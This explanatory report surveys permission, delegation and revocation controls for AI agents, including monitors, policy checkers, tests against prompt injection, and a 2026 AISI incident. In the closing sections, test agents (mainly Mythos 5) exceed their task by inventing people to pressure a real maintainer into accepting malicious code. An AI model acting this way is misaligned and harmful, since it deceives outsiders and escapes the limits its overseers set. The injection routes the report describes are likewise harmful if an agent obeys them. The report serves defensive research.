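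Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this situation in five cases. In each, someone cancelled the orchestrator's task, and a worker then attempted a transmission that had been legitimate until the cancellation. A fixed list of permitted destinations allowed all five transmissions, because the destinations were still on it. Their monitor blocked all five, because it found that a grant above the worker's own had been revoked. The result confirms that the code follows its rule, but it doesn't show how often real workers try to act after a task has been cancelled.

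Short expiry times work badly when tasks wait in a queue. If the formatter starts work at 12:10, a token issued at noon must last more than ten minutes, and outdated authority can then remain usable for ten minutes instead of 30 seconds. It is better for the formatter to request its token when it starts work, because the issuer can refuse at that point. Grants in the prototype built by Tran-Truong and colleagues have no expiry time, so one that everybody forgets to revoke stays valid indefinitely.

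### A specialist with two sources of authority

Authority does not form a tree when two orchestrators share a specialist, so cancelling a grant with all its descendants can stop work that should continue. Suppose the contract orchestrator and the billing orchestrator both delegate to the formatter, which delegates to a spell-checker. If the lawyer cancels the contract job and the system shuts down the formatter and everything below it, invoicing stops too.

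Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey published in November, describe VERA as a way to keep a shared agent working while at least one independent path to it remains valid. VERA treats delegations as arrows in a graph that begins with trusted roots, such as the user. Let reach(G) be the set of agents that someone can reach from a root by following the arrows in graph G. Revoking an arrow e should then remove authority from exactly these agents:

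T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

These are the agents that could be reached before the revocation but not after it. When the lawyer withdraws the contract orchestrator's delegation, the set is empty, because the billing path still reaches both the formatter and the spell-checker.

If an administrator withdraws both delegations at once, the software has to remove both arrows before it recalculates. If it calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately, the set of agents that lose authority is empty both times, so the formatter keeps its authority with no valid path left. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on about 40,000 sets of delegations in random graphs. In about 21% of cases, it left at least one agent with authority it should have lost.

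The VERA study ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems, and found shared agents in 13. It then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation. Cancelling the whole subtree gave the correct result in only 35.7% of them. In the 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid path, subtree cancellation cut the agent off every time and VERA never did. Cancelling only within one organization's registry missed agents in all 880 cases where authority had passed to another organization. VERA's perfect score follows from its definition of the correct answer, and the workflows were controlled examples. The more useful finding is that sharing appears in ordinary designs, since 31 of 47 workflow graphs extracted from open-source applications contained a step with more than one parent.

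The definition assumes that either path is enough, so it gives the wrong answer if the firm requires approval from both a partner and the client. The graph also has to represent one permission at a time, because the billing orchestrator's delegation is a reason for the formatter to keep access to invoices but not to the contract. A capability system can avoid much of this problem by giving the formatter two separate capabilities, each with its own parent, and cancelling only one. But the formatter may still have the contract's text in its working memory and a live capability to send invoices to clients. If it is a language model, it could paste that text into an invoice.

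### Revocation without a human decision

In these cases a person decides to cancel. Suresh and Gao also let their system revoke authority automatically, based on a trust score t between 0 and 1 for each agent. After a normal outcome, the score becomes t + r(1 − t). After an anomaly, it becomes t(1 − d). By default, an agent starts at 0.8, with r = 0.01 and d = 0.3, so each anomaly removes 30% of its current score. Three anomalies in a row produce this sequence:

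0.8 → 0.560 → 0.392 → 0.274

The agent loses the right to write data after the second anomaly. After the third, its score is below 0.3, and the system revokes all its remaining rights and isolates it.

The score falls much faster than it recovers. After one false alarm, an agent at 0.560 needs 79 consecutive normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. In the sample banking policy, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single mistaken alarm would block new payments for all that time. Frequent false alarms would make this permanent. In the long run, if a share p of outcomes are false alarms and the rest are normal, the average score, ignoring isolation, settles at:

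(1 − p)r / ((1 − p)r + pd)

With one false alarm in every hundred outcomes, the average is about 0.77, which is too low to permit sending money. With one in twenty, it is about 0.39, which is too low to permit writing anything. To keep the average at 0.8, the system can have no more than about one false alarm in 120 outcomes.

Refused requests also count as anomalies, so an agent loses trust when it makes an honest mistake about what it may do. Someone who only wants to disrupt the lawyer's work could plant a clause that provokes three refused requests. If the agent is an orchestrator, its specialists also lose the authority it gave them. Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings, which isolated the agent after one to ten anomalies, and the legitimate request in each trial still went through. But every trial also contained repeated anomalous behaviour, so the test doesn't measure how much false alarms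 would harm a well-behaved agent. The score also misses harm that nobody labels as an anomaly. If an authorized email leaks the contract and the system records it as normal, the agent's score rises.

OpenAI can stop the model itself instead of revoking its tools one by one. Under the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, a halt order stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds. *Control Room*, OpenAI's announcement of the central system that does this, adds that output also stops if the system goes down. According to OpenAI's explanation, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), monitoring models examine a job's reasoning and actions and can pause it directly if the risk is high enough. The software that runs the model then refuses the job's next request for output. The delay of up to 35 seconds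 comes from stored authorization answers, as it does with a revocation list, and OpenAI is working to eliminate it. An agent making two calls a second could make 70 calls during that delay.

### Data already read and actions already taken

Stopping a model does not cancel a request it has already sent to another service. Zhou and Zhang point out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. Once the formatter has stored a copy of the brief, only limits on where it can send data still help. Revocation also cannot recall a specialist's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, once someone has copied them.

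When authority is revoked, the outcome of an earlier request may still be unknown. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, whose request times out. Revoking the permission prevents a second attempt but does not reveal whether the first succeeded. The system has to ask the seller, and until it gets an answer it should count the item as possibly bought. Otherwise another agent might use the same permission to buy a second one. Some services ignore a repeated request if it has the same identifier, but an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the order or trying another shop, and the identifier then no longer matches.

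If the purchase did go through, the seller may offer a refund, but a disclosure can't be undone. If the formatter sent the full contract to the wrong client a second before the lawyer cancelled the task, the lawyer can only ask the client to delete it.

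## Who decides how much authority a task needs?

A monitor can keep an agent within its grant, but a person or a program has to write the grant first. The lawyer's request to summarize a contract does not list files, operations or addresses. If the contract refers to a fee schedule in a separate annex, the agent needs a second file that nobody could have listed at the start.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a harder case in *Progent*, in which a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must read other recent messages and post a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Alice's request and the attack both reach the agent as text that a tool returns. A fixed list of permissions broad enough for every such task would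 also allow the attack, and a list written for one task would be too narrow for the next.

Choosing the tools is only part of the decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the tool may receive, how much of its output returns to the model, and what a sub-agent inherits. A grant could show the model only the tools the lawyer's task needs and still let it send mail to any address.

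### A task may have no smallest grant

Even if the developer knows exactly which operations a task needs, there may be no single smallest grant that covers them. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied the public tables in which Microsoft and Google list the operations that each permission authorizes. A grant is sufficient for a task if it permits every operation the task needs, and it is smaller than a second grant if the second permits everything the first does and more. But two sufficient grants can each permit something that the other does not, and then neither is smaller.

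For example, an agent that reads project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use either a permission that covers 286 operations across 10 services or one that covers 565 across 27. The narrower permission lets the agent change data, while the broader one is read-only. The better choice depends on whether the user is more worried about damage or disclosure.

Xu found no unique smallest grant for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resource groupings. For Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's email, files and other services, the figure was between 29.8% and 33.3%, depending on the type of authorization. These tasks came from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't show how often real agents face the problem. Microsoft rates permissions on a four-level scale, but the ratings often don't distinguish between the candidates. In one task, a permission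 that reaches 355 endpoints had the same rating as one that reaches 11.

Xu also asked six frontier models to choose from lists of minimal and larger grants. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures, which were the numbers of operations, writes, services and administrative functions. The models were good at avoiding plainly excessive grants, but less so at finding the safest of the rest. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

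### A developer's list or a user's approval

A developer can write the agent's list of permitted tools before any request arrives. Colleagues can then review the list, and no injected text can change it. But the list has to cover everything the agent might be asked to do. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent every tool its role might need and leave all of them available for every task. A law firm's agent that sometimes emails clients would then still have its mail tool while reading a contract from the other side. Noyan would keep the role's list as an upper limit, narrow it for each task, and forbid certain combinations of permissions.

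The alternative is to ask the user. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes how often products did this at the end of 2025. Claude showed the user the function and arguments of every call to a custom tool server. OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked only before riskier operations, such as network access. The connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services like Gmail asked once, when the user set them up.

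Asking the user to approve every call gives them the most information, but Zhu and colleagues argue that it causes decision fatigue and users may end up approving everything without reading it. Their system asks about groups of related operations instead. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, it needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. When a language model played the user, asking about each operation separately required about four times as many confirmations.

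Real users do complain about prompts. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026), a post by a maintainer of a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lists repeated consent requests among the community's biggest problems. Complaints and simulated prompt counts support the claim that frequent prompts are a burden. It is plausible that tired users then approve something harmful, but this evidence doesn't show whether or how often they do. To measure that, researchers would need to plant attacks among real users' requests and vary the number of prompts.

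### A model that writes the policy

In Progent, a language model writes a policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. The policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and ordinary code checks every call against it. For the lawyer, it might allow the agent to read one file and create another. After a tool call, the model first decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

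Progent then compares the proposed policy with the current one. If the proposed policy allows only calls that the current one already allows, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. Progent makes the comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that the proposed policy would allow and the current one would not. If the clause in the contract leads the model to add a mail tool, the solver will find such a call.

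The solver can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate. It would flag the annex with the fee schedule just as it flags the mail tool. A developer can have Progent reject all expansions, accept them all, or send them to a person. Rejecting them all would stop the agent from completing Alice's request. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with prompt injections, only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person would have had fairly few to review. Shi and colleagues ran most of their tests with every expansion accepted, so those results depend mainly on how well the model writes policies. The solver also can't detect whether the first policy is too broad, because there is no earlier policy to compare it with.

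CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), sets a limit on authority for the whole task before any code repository text or tool output is available. An agent that delegates work can then propose a grant of authority for each sub-agent within that limit. Neither injected text nor useful information that the agent finds later can influence the limit.

MiniScope gives the model a smaller role. The model plans the tool calls, and a solver works out which OAuth scopes they require. It chooses scopes to minimize

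Σ cost(v) · x_v

where x_v is 1 if the grant includes scope v and 0 if it does not, and the chosen scopes must cover every planned call. This is better than picking the narrowest scope for each call separately. Suppose one call can use scope A or scope B, and another can use only B. Picking separately might grant both scopes when B alone is enough.

Zhu and colleagues base the cost of a scope on how many methods, or operations, it permits. If the cost is simply that number, the solver counts methods shared by overlapping scopes more than once, and can choose a broader scope than necessary. Suppose one narrow scope permits five methods, another permits six, and four methods are in both. Together they permit seven methods but have a cost of eleven, so the solver would choose a single scope that permits those seven and one more, at a cost of eight.

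When Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the scopes themselves, the models often chose scopes that were too broad. For tasks that involved several applications, GPT-5's scopes permitted 12% more methods on average than the solver's, and those chosen by Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, permitted more than twice as many as the solver's. The newer models in Xu's tests did much better, although they chose from prepared lists.

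MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope that the agent doesn't already have. If an injected instruction adds deleting emails to the plan, the user sees a request for permission to delete and can refuse. This doesn't prevent misuse of a scope the user has already approved. Once the lawyer has approved sending mail, MiniScope doesn't check the recipient, so the clause could make the agent send the brief to someone else.

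### Checking where each part of a grant came from

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, address the redirected brief with a system called INTENTCAP. A model proposes each grant, and fixed code checks that every field was filled from the right source. INTENTCAP recognizes four sources:

| Source | What it may supply | In the lawyer's task |
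|---|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, selected objects, permitted destinations and approvals | This contract and the client's address |
| Workflow instructions | The procedure | Read, summarize, format, send |
| Tool descriptions | How to call a tool and which credentials it uses | A mail tool that takes a recipient and a body |
| Runtime environment | Values found during the task | The contract's text |

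None of these sources may fill a field that belongs to another. The system works as follows:

1. It labels each input by where it enters. User messages count as the user's request, and anything a tool returns counts as the runtime environment.
2. It extracts the most the user has authorized from structured parts of the request, such as selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals.
3. A language model proposes a lease, which is a short-lived grant for one operation. The lease specifies the object, the arguments, how often the agent may use it, when it expires and how far the agent may delegate it.
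4. The checker confirms that each field came from its proper source and that the lease stays within what the user authorized. For a destination, the lease must point to the place in the user's request that contains it.
5. If every check passes, the checker records the use of the lease and lets the action proceed. A lease for one email expires once the agent has sent it.

In Zheng and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named GitHub repository (an online store for code). Hidden text in one PDF names a different repository. The model may put that name into a lease, but the checker will reject the lease because the name does not appear in the user's request. This check is stricter than a list of approved destinations. If the lawyer's firm allows mail to fifty clients and the clause names one of them, the list permits the message,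 but INTENTCAP blocks it because the address came from the contract.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and INTENTCAP accepted none that it should have rejected. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate test. Since these were recorded events, the results mainly confirm that the checker follows its rules. Removing the distinctions between sources was more informative. When they merged all four sources into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied, or 94%. When it merely treated runtime data as if it came from tool descriptions, it wrongly accepted 43%.

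Knowing where an address came from doesn't establish whether the lawyer meant to use it for a particular message. If the request names both the client and the accounts department, both addresses come from the user, and a misled model could swap them unless the request ties each address to a document. The body of a message may also contain text from the runtime environment, including the whole contract.

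The rule is awkward when the right destination is in a document. If the lawyer says to send the brief to the address on the last page of the contract, the agent has to take the address from there. INTENTCAP allows such mixing only for ordinary data or when the user has authorized the selection, and here the other side wrote the address. Zheng and colleagues have not yet measured how often complete attacks succeed, how much delay the checks add, or how well the system resists attackers who target its labels.

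### Showing a risky tool only when the task needs it

The agent doesn't need to see a mail tool while it reads the contract. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) proposes Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), which hides a tool until the task requires it. Each tool has a description of what must be true before the agent uses it, what will be true afterwards, and how risky it is. A risky tool also has authorization conditions, such as a confirmed recipient. RACG searches for a sequence of tools that reaches the goal, and shows the agent only the tools in that sequence that it can use next. It keeps a risky tool hidden until trusted steps have met its authorization conditions.

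When there are several routes to the goal, RACG picks the one with the lowest score:

number of steps + λ × total risk

RACG assigns low-, medium- and high-risk tools values of 0, 1 and 4, and multiplies them by λ. Using a high-risk tool therefore adds as much to the score as eight extra steps when λ = 2, the default, but only as much as two when λ = 0.5. At the lower setting, RACG blocked half of the tasks that needed an authorized risky action, because it chose short routes through risky tools whose conditions had not been met and then refused to show those tools. With the higher penalty, it took the longer routes through the authorization steps and completed every task.

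In the tests, a simulated agent obeyed every injected instruction for which it had a tool. When it could see all of the roughly 100 tools, every attack succeeded. When it saw only tools useful for the next step, chosen without regard to risk, 25% of attacks succeeded. With RACG, none did. The rate also fell from 25% to zero with seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. These results are expected because an agent cannot call a tool that the system has removed.

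The guarantee depends on who can declare a condition met. Iyer and Suresh Babu found that the defense fails if injected text can declare it. In their benchmark, reading an email is enough to mark the recipient as confirmed, although the system is supposed to rely on verified metadata and ignore the message's text. RACG also does not check the send tool's arguments once the tool appears. If the lawyer wants the brief emailed, the tool will be hidden while the agent reads the contract but visible at the end, when the clause is still in the model's working text.

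### What happens when the grant is wrong

Whoever writes the grant will sometimes make mistakes. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping their DelegateGuard monitor the same and changing only the grants and labels it received. They ran 45 attacks and 45 matching legitimate actions under eleven configurations, including these:

| Grant or labels | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions blocked |
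|---|---|---|
| Minimal grant | 0 | 0 |
| One extra outside sink | 30 | 0 |
| Missing labels | 0 | 0 |
| Missing labels and an extra outside sink | 30 | 0 |
| One unneeded operation | 0 | 0 |
| No permission to transmit | 0 | 45 |
| Purpose too general | 0 | 45 |

The extra sink was the kind of web address a developer might add for convenience. With it in the grant, the monitor permitted every attack except the 15 that relied on revoked authority. The number of permitted attacks depends on the test's design, because the attacks used the address that the faulty grant allowed. The monitor would still have blocked an attempt to send data elsewhere.

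Although a more general purpose should permit more, it blocked all legitimate work, probably because the broader name failed DelegateGuard's string comparison.

The dangerous mistake didn't block anything, so users would have had no reason to report it. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore require a user's confirmation or an organization's rule before a new outside sink is added to a grant. Asking the user here seems a good use of their limited attention, even if other permissions are automatic.

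### What deployed systems grant by default

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that Carleton helps maintain. The July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) make authorization optional. A tool server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates directly with the agent's client should take its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings of the account or process that runs it. This is a form of ambient authority. If those settings contain the lawyer's mail password, the server can use it even when the current task doesn't require it.

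Remote servers that follow the rules use OAuth. When a server refuses a first request, it should tell the client which scopes the client needs. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only what basic use requires, but its author may include more. If the server publishes no list, the client requests no particular scope, and the token may cover everything the server offers.

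If the agent later needs more authority, the client should request a new token that covers both the additional scopes and all the earlier ones. This saves the user from approving the same access twice, but the agent's authority grows as it works. An agent that needed to send mail on Monday may still be able to send it on Tuesday, when it reads the contract. But the rules limit each token to one server and forbid servers from passing tokens on, so a formatting server cannot use its token to reach the lawyer's mail.

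Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the changes. Companies can now use an extension that gives employees access to all their connected servers through a single login. With this extension, an administrator decides on access before anyone knows what the task will be, which removes the repeated prompts that Carleton describes.

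Software built on top of these connections often leaves the same gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All let developers choose which tools an agent can see, but by default none checks whether each call, with its particular arguments, is authorized. Finished products can also request more access than they need. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only but requested permission to change and delete emails. Its scopes covered 50 methods when 32 would have been enough.

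Many organizations have meanwhile been removing requirements for human approval. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026, Help Net Security) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. When asked for their two main controls on AI, only about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organizations find these limits hard to define and don't want to disrupt a useful agent. He said they plan to add restrictions once they understand the agent better, but rarely do.

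## How well do the limits hold in tests and in real incidents?

An agent can exceed its user's wishes because an outsider misleads it, as the other side hopes to do in the contract example, or because it goes too far on its own while trying to finish a task. Researchers have mostly tested misled agents, since they can plant an instruction, run the agent many times and count how often the attack works. The best evidence about agents that go too far on their own comes from two incidents in July 2026, when models being tested acted against real people and companies.

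### The AgentDojo benchmark

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, simulates an agent's work with a bank account, a travel service, a Slack workspace and office applications. The version that Suresh and Gao used to test AGENTCAP contains 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases, each of which adds a prompt injection to an ordinary task. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and a transaction record contains an instruction to send money to someone else.

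Researchers report three figures from such a test: the share of users' tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate. The attack success rate is hard to interpret without the other two, because a monitor that refused every tool call would reduce it to zero and leave the agent useless.

### How AGENTCAP decides whether to allow a call

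AGENTCAP sits between the agent and its tools. For every call, the agent has to state the tool, the arguments and an intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine then issues a signed token for that call if seven conditions hold:

1. The system has not isolated the agent for earlier misbehaviour.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalog.
3. The sensitive arguments come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy lists the declared intent as a permitted use of this tool.
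5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for any steps that must come first.
7. The new token would not complete a combination of permissions that the policy forbids.

In the sample banking policy, an agent must hold a token for checking the balance before it can get one for sending money. The payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. Before a payment request reaches the bank, a separate gateway checks that the token has not expired or been used up, and that it matches the agent, the action and the account.

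The model declares the intent and can misstate it, as with the purposes in DelegateGuard, so the main protection against a redirected payment is the check on sources. Whoever writes the policy marks the user's instructions and certain fields that the application fills in as trusted. Free text from documents and messages is untrusted. AGENTCAP records where each value appeared and rejects a payment if the recipient appeared only in untrusted text. The user can still pay a bill that arrives by email if they also name the recipient.

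AGENTCAP's check resembles the source check in INTENTCAP but applies only to the arguments the policy's author has listed. Suresh and Gao also tested AGENTCAP with live models on complete tasks, whereas INTENTCAP's results come from recorded events.

Expiry times and call limits are a poor substitute for such checks. In a small scripted scenario, Suresh and Gao tested a version of the system that had only a token expiry time and a call limit. It let eight calls through before reaching the limit, because it could not distinguish an attacker's calls from legitimate ones. AGENTCAP blocked all three malicious calls in that scenario and completed the intended work.

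### What AGENTCAP blocked and what it cost

Suresh and Gao tested GPT-4o (from 2024) and the newer GPT-5.4, each with and without AGENTCAP, on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. In InjecAgent's 1,054 attacked cases, the attacker tries either to do direct harm or to steal data.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | Attack success with AGENTCAP | User's task completed under attack, without | User's task completed under attack, with |
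|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

The limits modestly reduced task completion when no attack was under way. GPT-4o's completion rate on AgentDojo fell by 3.1 percentage points, or three of the 97 tasks, and GPT-5.4's fell by 7.2 points, or seven tasks. Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, so a difference of three tasks could be chance, but the fall in attack success is far too large to be. Each check took less than a fifth of a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to write a call.

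Suresh and Gao also ran Progent, the system in which a model writes the policy, on the same AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o. Progent stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP, but it completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks and 59.64% of tasks under attack, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AGENTCAP. They explain that Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values the model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls that used other values.

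The comparison is also between policies written by people and policies written by GPT-4o. Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each AgentDojo setting after reading descriptions of its tools and its users' tasks, and froze it before the tests. None of their rules refers to a particular attack, but they knew every task the agent would have to do, which a law firm setting up an agent would not. The results therefore show what a careful policy can achieve on a known set of tasks. A firm whose users ask for unexpected things would probably see more refusals or write a looser policy.

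The attacks that still worked with GPT-4o fell into three groups. Some aimed only to change what the agent told the user, which no check on tool calls can stop. Others used an argument that the policy had not listed as sensitive. The rest put a false value into a listed argument through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Suresh and Gao attribute the last two groups to fixable gaps in the policy.

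Those gaps were presumably still there when GPT-5.4 ran, because Suresh and Gao had frozen the policies. If so, AGENTCAP only partly explains the zero for GPT-5.4, because the model also happened not to follow any of the attacks that could have passed through a gap.

The result of zero successful attacks out of 949 is also less reassuring than it looks, because real attackers don't choose their attacks at random. If the 949 were a random sample of all possible attacks, the result would suggest a true success rate below about 0.3%. But an adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and designs attacks around it, would look for the unmarked field or the unlisted argument and use it every time. Suresh and Gao leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work. Until someone does them, the benchmark figures are best read as results against attackers who don't know the defence is there.

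### DelegateGuard and a plain list of destinations

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard, their monitor with a central table of grants, on agents that hand work to each other. They used five workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarizing a contract, reviewing code and writing notes on customers. They ran each workflow with three arrangements of agents and, for each arrangement, tried the attacker's text in three places: a tool's output, shared memory, or a message from another agent. This gave 45 attacked runs, plus 45 matching runs without an attack. The agents could talk freely, and when the monitor refused an action, it explained why and let the agent change its plan once.

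Data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. With the monitor on, the agents also completed all 45 ordinary runs. The model did not always change its behavior after a refusal. In one email task, it used its second chance to try sending the data to the same forbidden address, and the monitor had to block it again.

All nine leaks came from the code review workflow, in which the agent has information about a software flaw that is still secret and must post a comment on a public repository. Each of the five workflows had nine attacked runs, so the monitor stopped every leak in the other four and none in code review. The 20% leak rate therefore reflects the benchmark's mix of tasks more than the strength of the monitor. A company might see no such leaks or a great many, depending on how often its agents write to public places.

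Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any monitor of this type has the same weakness, because it doesn't look at the content or the amount of data. Suppose it permits a harmless comment on a public repository. A comment that contains the secret can have the same actor, purpose, labels, operation and sink, so the monitor must permit that too. The monitor therefore allows some leak through every permitted sink that outsiders can see.

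A filter that checks the content of messages can close this gap. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried one that blocked any message containing a marker they had planted in the secret data. It stopped all the leaks but also blocked four of five legitimate actions, because those had to carry the same data to the user or to an internal note. In ordinary use, a filter would have no planted marker to look for and could miss a secret that the model had rephrased.

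A comparison with an allowlist, here a fixed list of the destinations each workflow may use, is less favorable to DelegateGuard. Tran-Truong and colleagues wrote 26 attacks for an adversary who knows the limits. Most stay inside the agent's grant, for instance by declaring that secret data has no label or by passing it to a second agent through shared memory. They then added ten cases that a list of destinations cannot express. Five are the cancelled tasks described earlier, and in the other five the agent sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

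| Protection | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, of 5 | Actions allowed after cancellation, of 5 | Wrong data allowed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Allowlist | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DelegateGuard and the allowlist let through the same three leaks, all through the public comment. They also tied at a leak rate of 20% when scripted agents ran the complete workflows. In a larger set of 93 attacks, DelegateGuard did slightly better, allowing 9 leaks to the allowlist's 12. It had a clear advantage in the ten added cases, where it blocked every action and the allowlist blocked none.

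Even the wrong-data result depends on honest labels, because the monitor in these tests used labels that the agent itself declared. An agent that declares no labels always passes the label check, since the empty set is a subset of every set. Tran-Truong and colleagues intend the software that fetches the data to attach labels that agents can't remove. Without that, a dishonest agent could get the five blocked actions permitted.

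For a short task with one destination, a simple allowlist seems to give most of the protection, and a developer who has nothing else should start there. The benchmark favours the allowlist, though, because every workflow has exactly one legitimate destination and its own list, which makes the list about as narrow as a grant. A law firm that kept one list for all its work would have to include every client, and an agent could then send one client's contract to another. Grants are worth the extra work where one agent serves many clients, or where people often cancel work that is still in a queue.

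The 90-run study used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is easy to fool. In a separate test of single actions, it proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 cases, and the even smaller Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. Only a supporting check used larger open models, and its remaining leaks again came through code review. No test used a frontier model. A frontier model would probably follow fewer of the injected instructions, so the 38 leaks without a monitor may overstate the danger. But it might also be better at misusing its authority, so the nine leaks with the monitor could understate the danger in other kinds of work.

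An attack success rate measures how often particular attackers succeeded against particular agents. Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluators should also examine which unauthorized effects a system leaves possible, including those no agent has yet caused. An agent with unnecessary access can pass every test until a new model uses that access, which is roughly what happened to the UK government's testers.

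### Unrestricted internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous skills. In July 2026, it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. One agent, running Anthropic's model Mythos 5, instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

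Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, an article for the news site VentureBeat, reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, confirms these figures. The models differed widely. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so they were not independent events.

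None of the agents broke out of the test environment. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as it usually did in such tests, so the agents had fewer restrictions than those the public can use. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone because, according to AISI, that had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

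A mistake in the setup partly explains this behaviour. In some runs, the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. But AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to succeed in the intended way.

AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test could have detected the behaviour earlier.

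### Whether an instruction would have stopped Mythos 5

AISI could have told the agents to stay away from real people. To find out how much difference such information makes, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI recreated the incident in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). A model on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it doesn't run out of room. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, then let the model continue. A simulator supplied the replies to its tool calls, and nothing reached the internet.

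The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. When Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 samples and attacked in the other three.

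A plain prohibition therefore helped a great deal, and AISI would have been better off with one. The experiment put the prohibition only in a summary, and it may work even better in the user's instructions. But a network rule blocking the project's website would have stopped all 25.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They read each model's reasoning to see why it stopped when it did.

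| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
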